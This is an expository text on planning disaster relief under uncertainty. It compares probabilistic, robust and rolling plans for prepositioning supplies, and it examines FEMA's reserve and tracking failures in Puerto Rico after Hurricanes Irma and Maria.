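Some relief decisions must be made before there is a storm to forecast. Shehadeh and Tucker (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization Models for Location and Inventory Prepositioning of Disaster Relief Supplies*, compared ways of choosing warehouses and stocks of water, food and medical kits for a hurricane season in the southeastern United States. The probabilistic plan relied on an estimated distribution of demand and damage. The distributionally robust plan used only means and ranges, and was designed for the worst distribution consistent with them. Three mixed plans gave some weight to each approach.

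The table shows results, in millions of dollars, for a season with four minor and two major hurricanes. For the last column, Shehadeh and Tucker drew demand from a flatter distribution and extended its range by 25% at each end.

| Plan | Spent before the season | Total cost, right distribution | Shortage cost, right distribution | Shortage cost, wrong distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 59 | 105 | 2.0 | 34.6 |
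| Mixed, least cautious | 75 | 116 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Mixed, middle | 98 | 134 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Mixed, most cautious | 128 | 180 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Distributionally robust | 129 | 183 | 0.08 | 0.003 |

If the distribution is right, the robust plan costs \$78 million more than the probabilistic one and prevents only about \$2 million of shortages. If the distribution is wrong, the robust plan nearly eliminates shortages and has a lower total cost. The least cautious mixed plan looks like a good compromise, because it costs about 10% more than the probabilistic plan when the distribution is right and cuts the shortage cost by 70% when it is wrong.

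More than half of the robust plan's extra cost comes from unused stock. Shehadeh and Tucker assume that keeping an unused item costs as much as buying it. The extra cost would be much lower for tarps that an agency can keep for the next season, but would fall less for food that expires.

The value they put on a shortage, four times the purchase price, also matters. At the \$5.16 per meal in the Puerto Rico audit, a missing meal would count as a loss of about \$21, which seems low for someone with nothing else to eat. A higher value would favour the cautious plans. Shehadeh and Tucker point out that the people who depend on relief may bear most of the harm from a wrong distribution.

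The second test, which used data from a 2010 earthquake in Yushu, China, was less favourable to caution. The robust plan spent 56% more on supplies than the probabilistic plan. It had the lowest costs after the disaster, but its total cost was higher than the probabilistic plan's. A mixed plan had the lowest total cost.

### Planning again as conditions change

An agency can also revise its plan as it learns more. Chang and colleagues simulated relief deliveries in New Orleans over five periods after a hurricane, with damage, demand and supply changing between periods. One planner fixed at the start its main decisions, such as stock levels and when to open depots. Another solved the whole problem again each period, using the latest conditions, and carried out only the next step.

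When plans allowed for many possible futures, solving the problem again cut the total cost by 11.6%. Logistics spending rose by 37%, but deprivation cost, which grows with the time people go without supplies, fell by 77%.

Chang and colleagues also tested planners that prepared only for average conditions. The table gives total costs in thousands of dollars, first with the ordinary weight on deprivation and then with five times that weight.

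| Plan | Ordinary weight | Five times the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, average conditions | 982 | 1,155 |
| Fixed, many possible futures | 221 | 533 |
| Revised, average conditions | 195 | 300 |
| Revised, many possible futures | 196 | 224 |

The fixed plan for average conditions was very expensive because it used air deliveries, at 50 times the cost of ground transport, whenever conditions differed from the average. Revising the plan each period removed most of that cost. Preparing for many futures then barely changed the total cost under the ordinary weight, although it cut deprivation from 76 to 21. Under the higher weight, it reduced the total by a quarter. Frequent revision can therefore replace some of the caution in a plan, but less of it when people suffer badly from delays.

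The data were synthetic, and unlike FEMA, the planner was given the true state of the network and its stocks at the start of each period. A planner that revises its plan every day from wrong container records may only redirect trucks from one wrong place to another.

### Caution when delay costs lives

For a company, caution usually means giving up some profit. For a relief agency, it often means that different people go without.

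Sending supplies early helps if the storm keeps to its predicted path. If it turns, the supplies may be far from the people who need them, or in the storm's way. In the Noru example, sending water 49 hours ahead left 29% of demand unmet on average, compared with 20% when it was sent 25 hours ahead.

Sending more supplies to one disaster can leave less for others. After Hurricane Harvey, FEMA's suppliers of ready-to-eat meals were already working at capacity, so FEMA sent Puerto Rico boxes of snacks that included cookies and candy. Officials there counted about 12 boxes as one meal. Large shipments can also block the ports and depots that urgent goods pass through.

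Keeping a reserve harms people who need the goods now. After Hurricane Irma, FEMA sent supplies from its Puerto Rico warehouse to the US Virgin Islands. By 15 September it had removed 90% of the bottled water, 61% of the meals and all the tarps and cots, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FEMA Emptied Its Puerto Rico Warehouse Just Before Maria Struck*. Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico five days later and closed its ports.

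In hindsight, FEMA should have kept more. But a tarp sent to the Virgin Islands was almost certain to be useful, while a tarp kept in Puerto Rico would help only if another storm struck before FEMA restocked. If the chance of that was 10%, a kept tarp had to do ten times as much good in that storm to be worth keeping. That is possible, since a closed port makes goods already on the island much more valuable. Keeping the last few tarps is also easier to justify than keeping the first ones, as long as the people with the most urgent need have received theirs.

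A reserve that can go to either place does less harm. FEMA's *2017 Hurricane After-Action Report* (2025), a web page that answers press criticism, states that the agency placed supplies offshore while Maria made landfall and that supplies "did not run out". FEMA can hold a ship offshore until it knows which island needs help most, but the ship can't unload while the ports are closed, and people can't use supplies that the agency can't distribute.

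### Bad model or bad management?

Auditors can check whether an outdated model caused a failure by asking whether the failure would still have happened with a correct one. With a correct forecast of the blackout, FEMA would have had a reason to prepare more generators. It could still have lost track of its containers, because the problems with seals and missing delivery papers did not depend on the strength of the storm.

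Other failures have both causes. FEMA's advance contract with its shipping company covered placing supplies in the US Virgin Islands and had a limit of \$4 million. The company billed about \$159 million for the much larger operation. A 2011 exercise had shown that Puerto Rico would need extensive federal help with moving supplies, but FEMA hadn't planned properly for shipping goods across the ocean, and the contract didn't reflect what the exercise had found.

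The explanation also depends on who gives it. Inspectors check whether an agency followed its procedures and the law, so they are likely to find failures of management. FEMA (2018), the agency's own review, attributes the tracking problems to staff shortages as well as poor processes, and notes that the agency was already supporting 692 declared disasters when the season's storms and wildfires came. Both accounts may be correct. Overworked staff are more likely to skip paperwork, and having too few staff for several disasters at once is partly a forecasting mistake.

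Missing records also limit the audit. DHS OIG had to rely on the same logistics system that had lost track of the goods, and it couldn't verify how much reached survivors. After correcting the data and comparing it with interviews and the survey, DHS OIG judged it good enough for its main conclusions. But the records can't show how many people went without water because of a wrong forecast, a lost container or a blocked road.

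Comparing tracked and untracked containers on the same routes would give a better estimate of how much tracking helps. The Puerto Rico data are poorly suited to this comparison because FEMA recorded satellite positions for only 3.4% of shipments within the island, and those may have gone to places that were easier to reach. In a future operation, an agency short of working trackers could assign them at random and compare delivery times. Logs like those suggested for ordering agents would also let auditors see whether a planner lacked correct information or ignored it.
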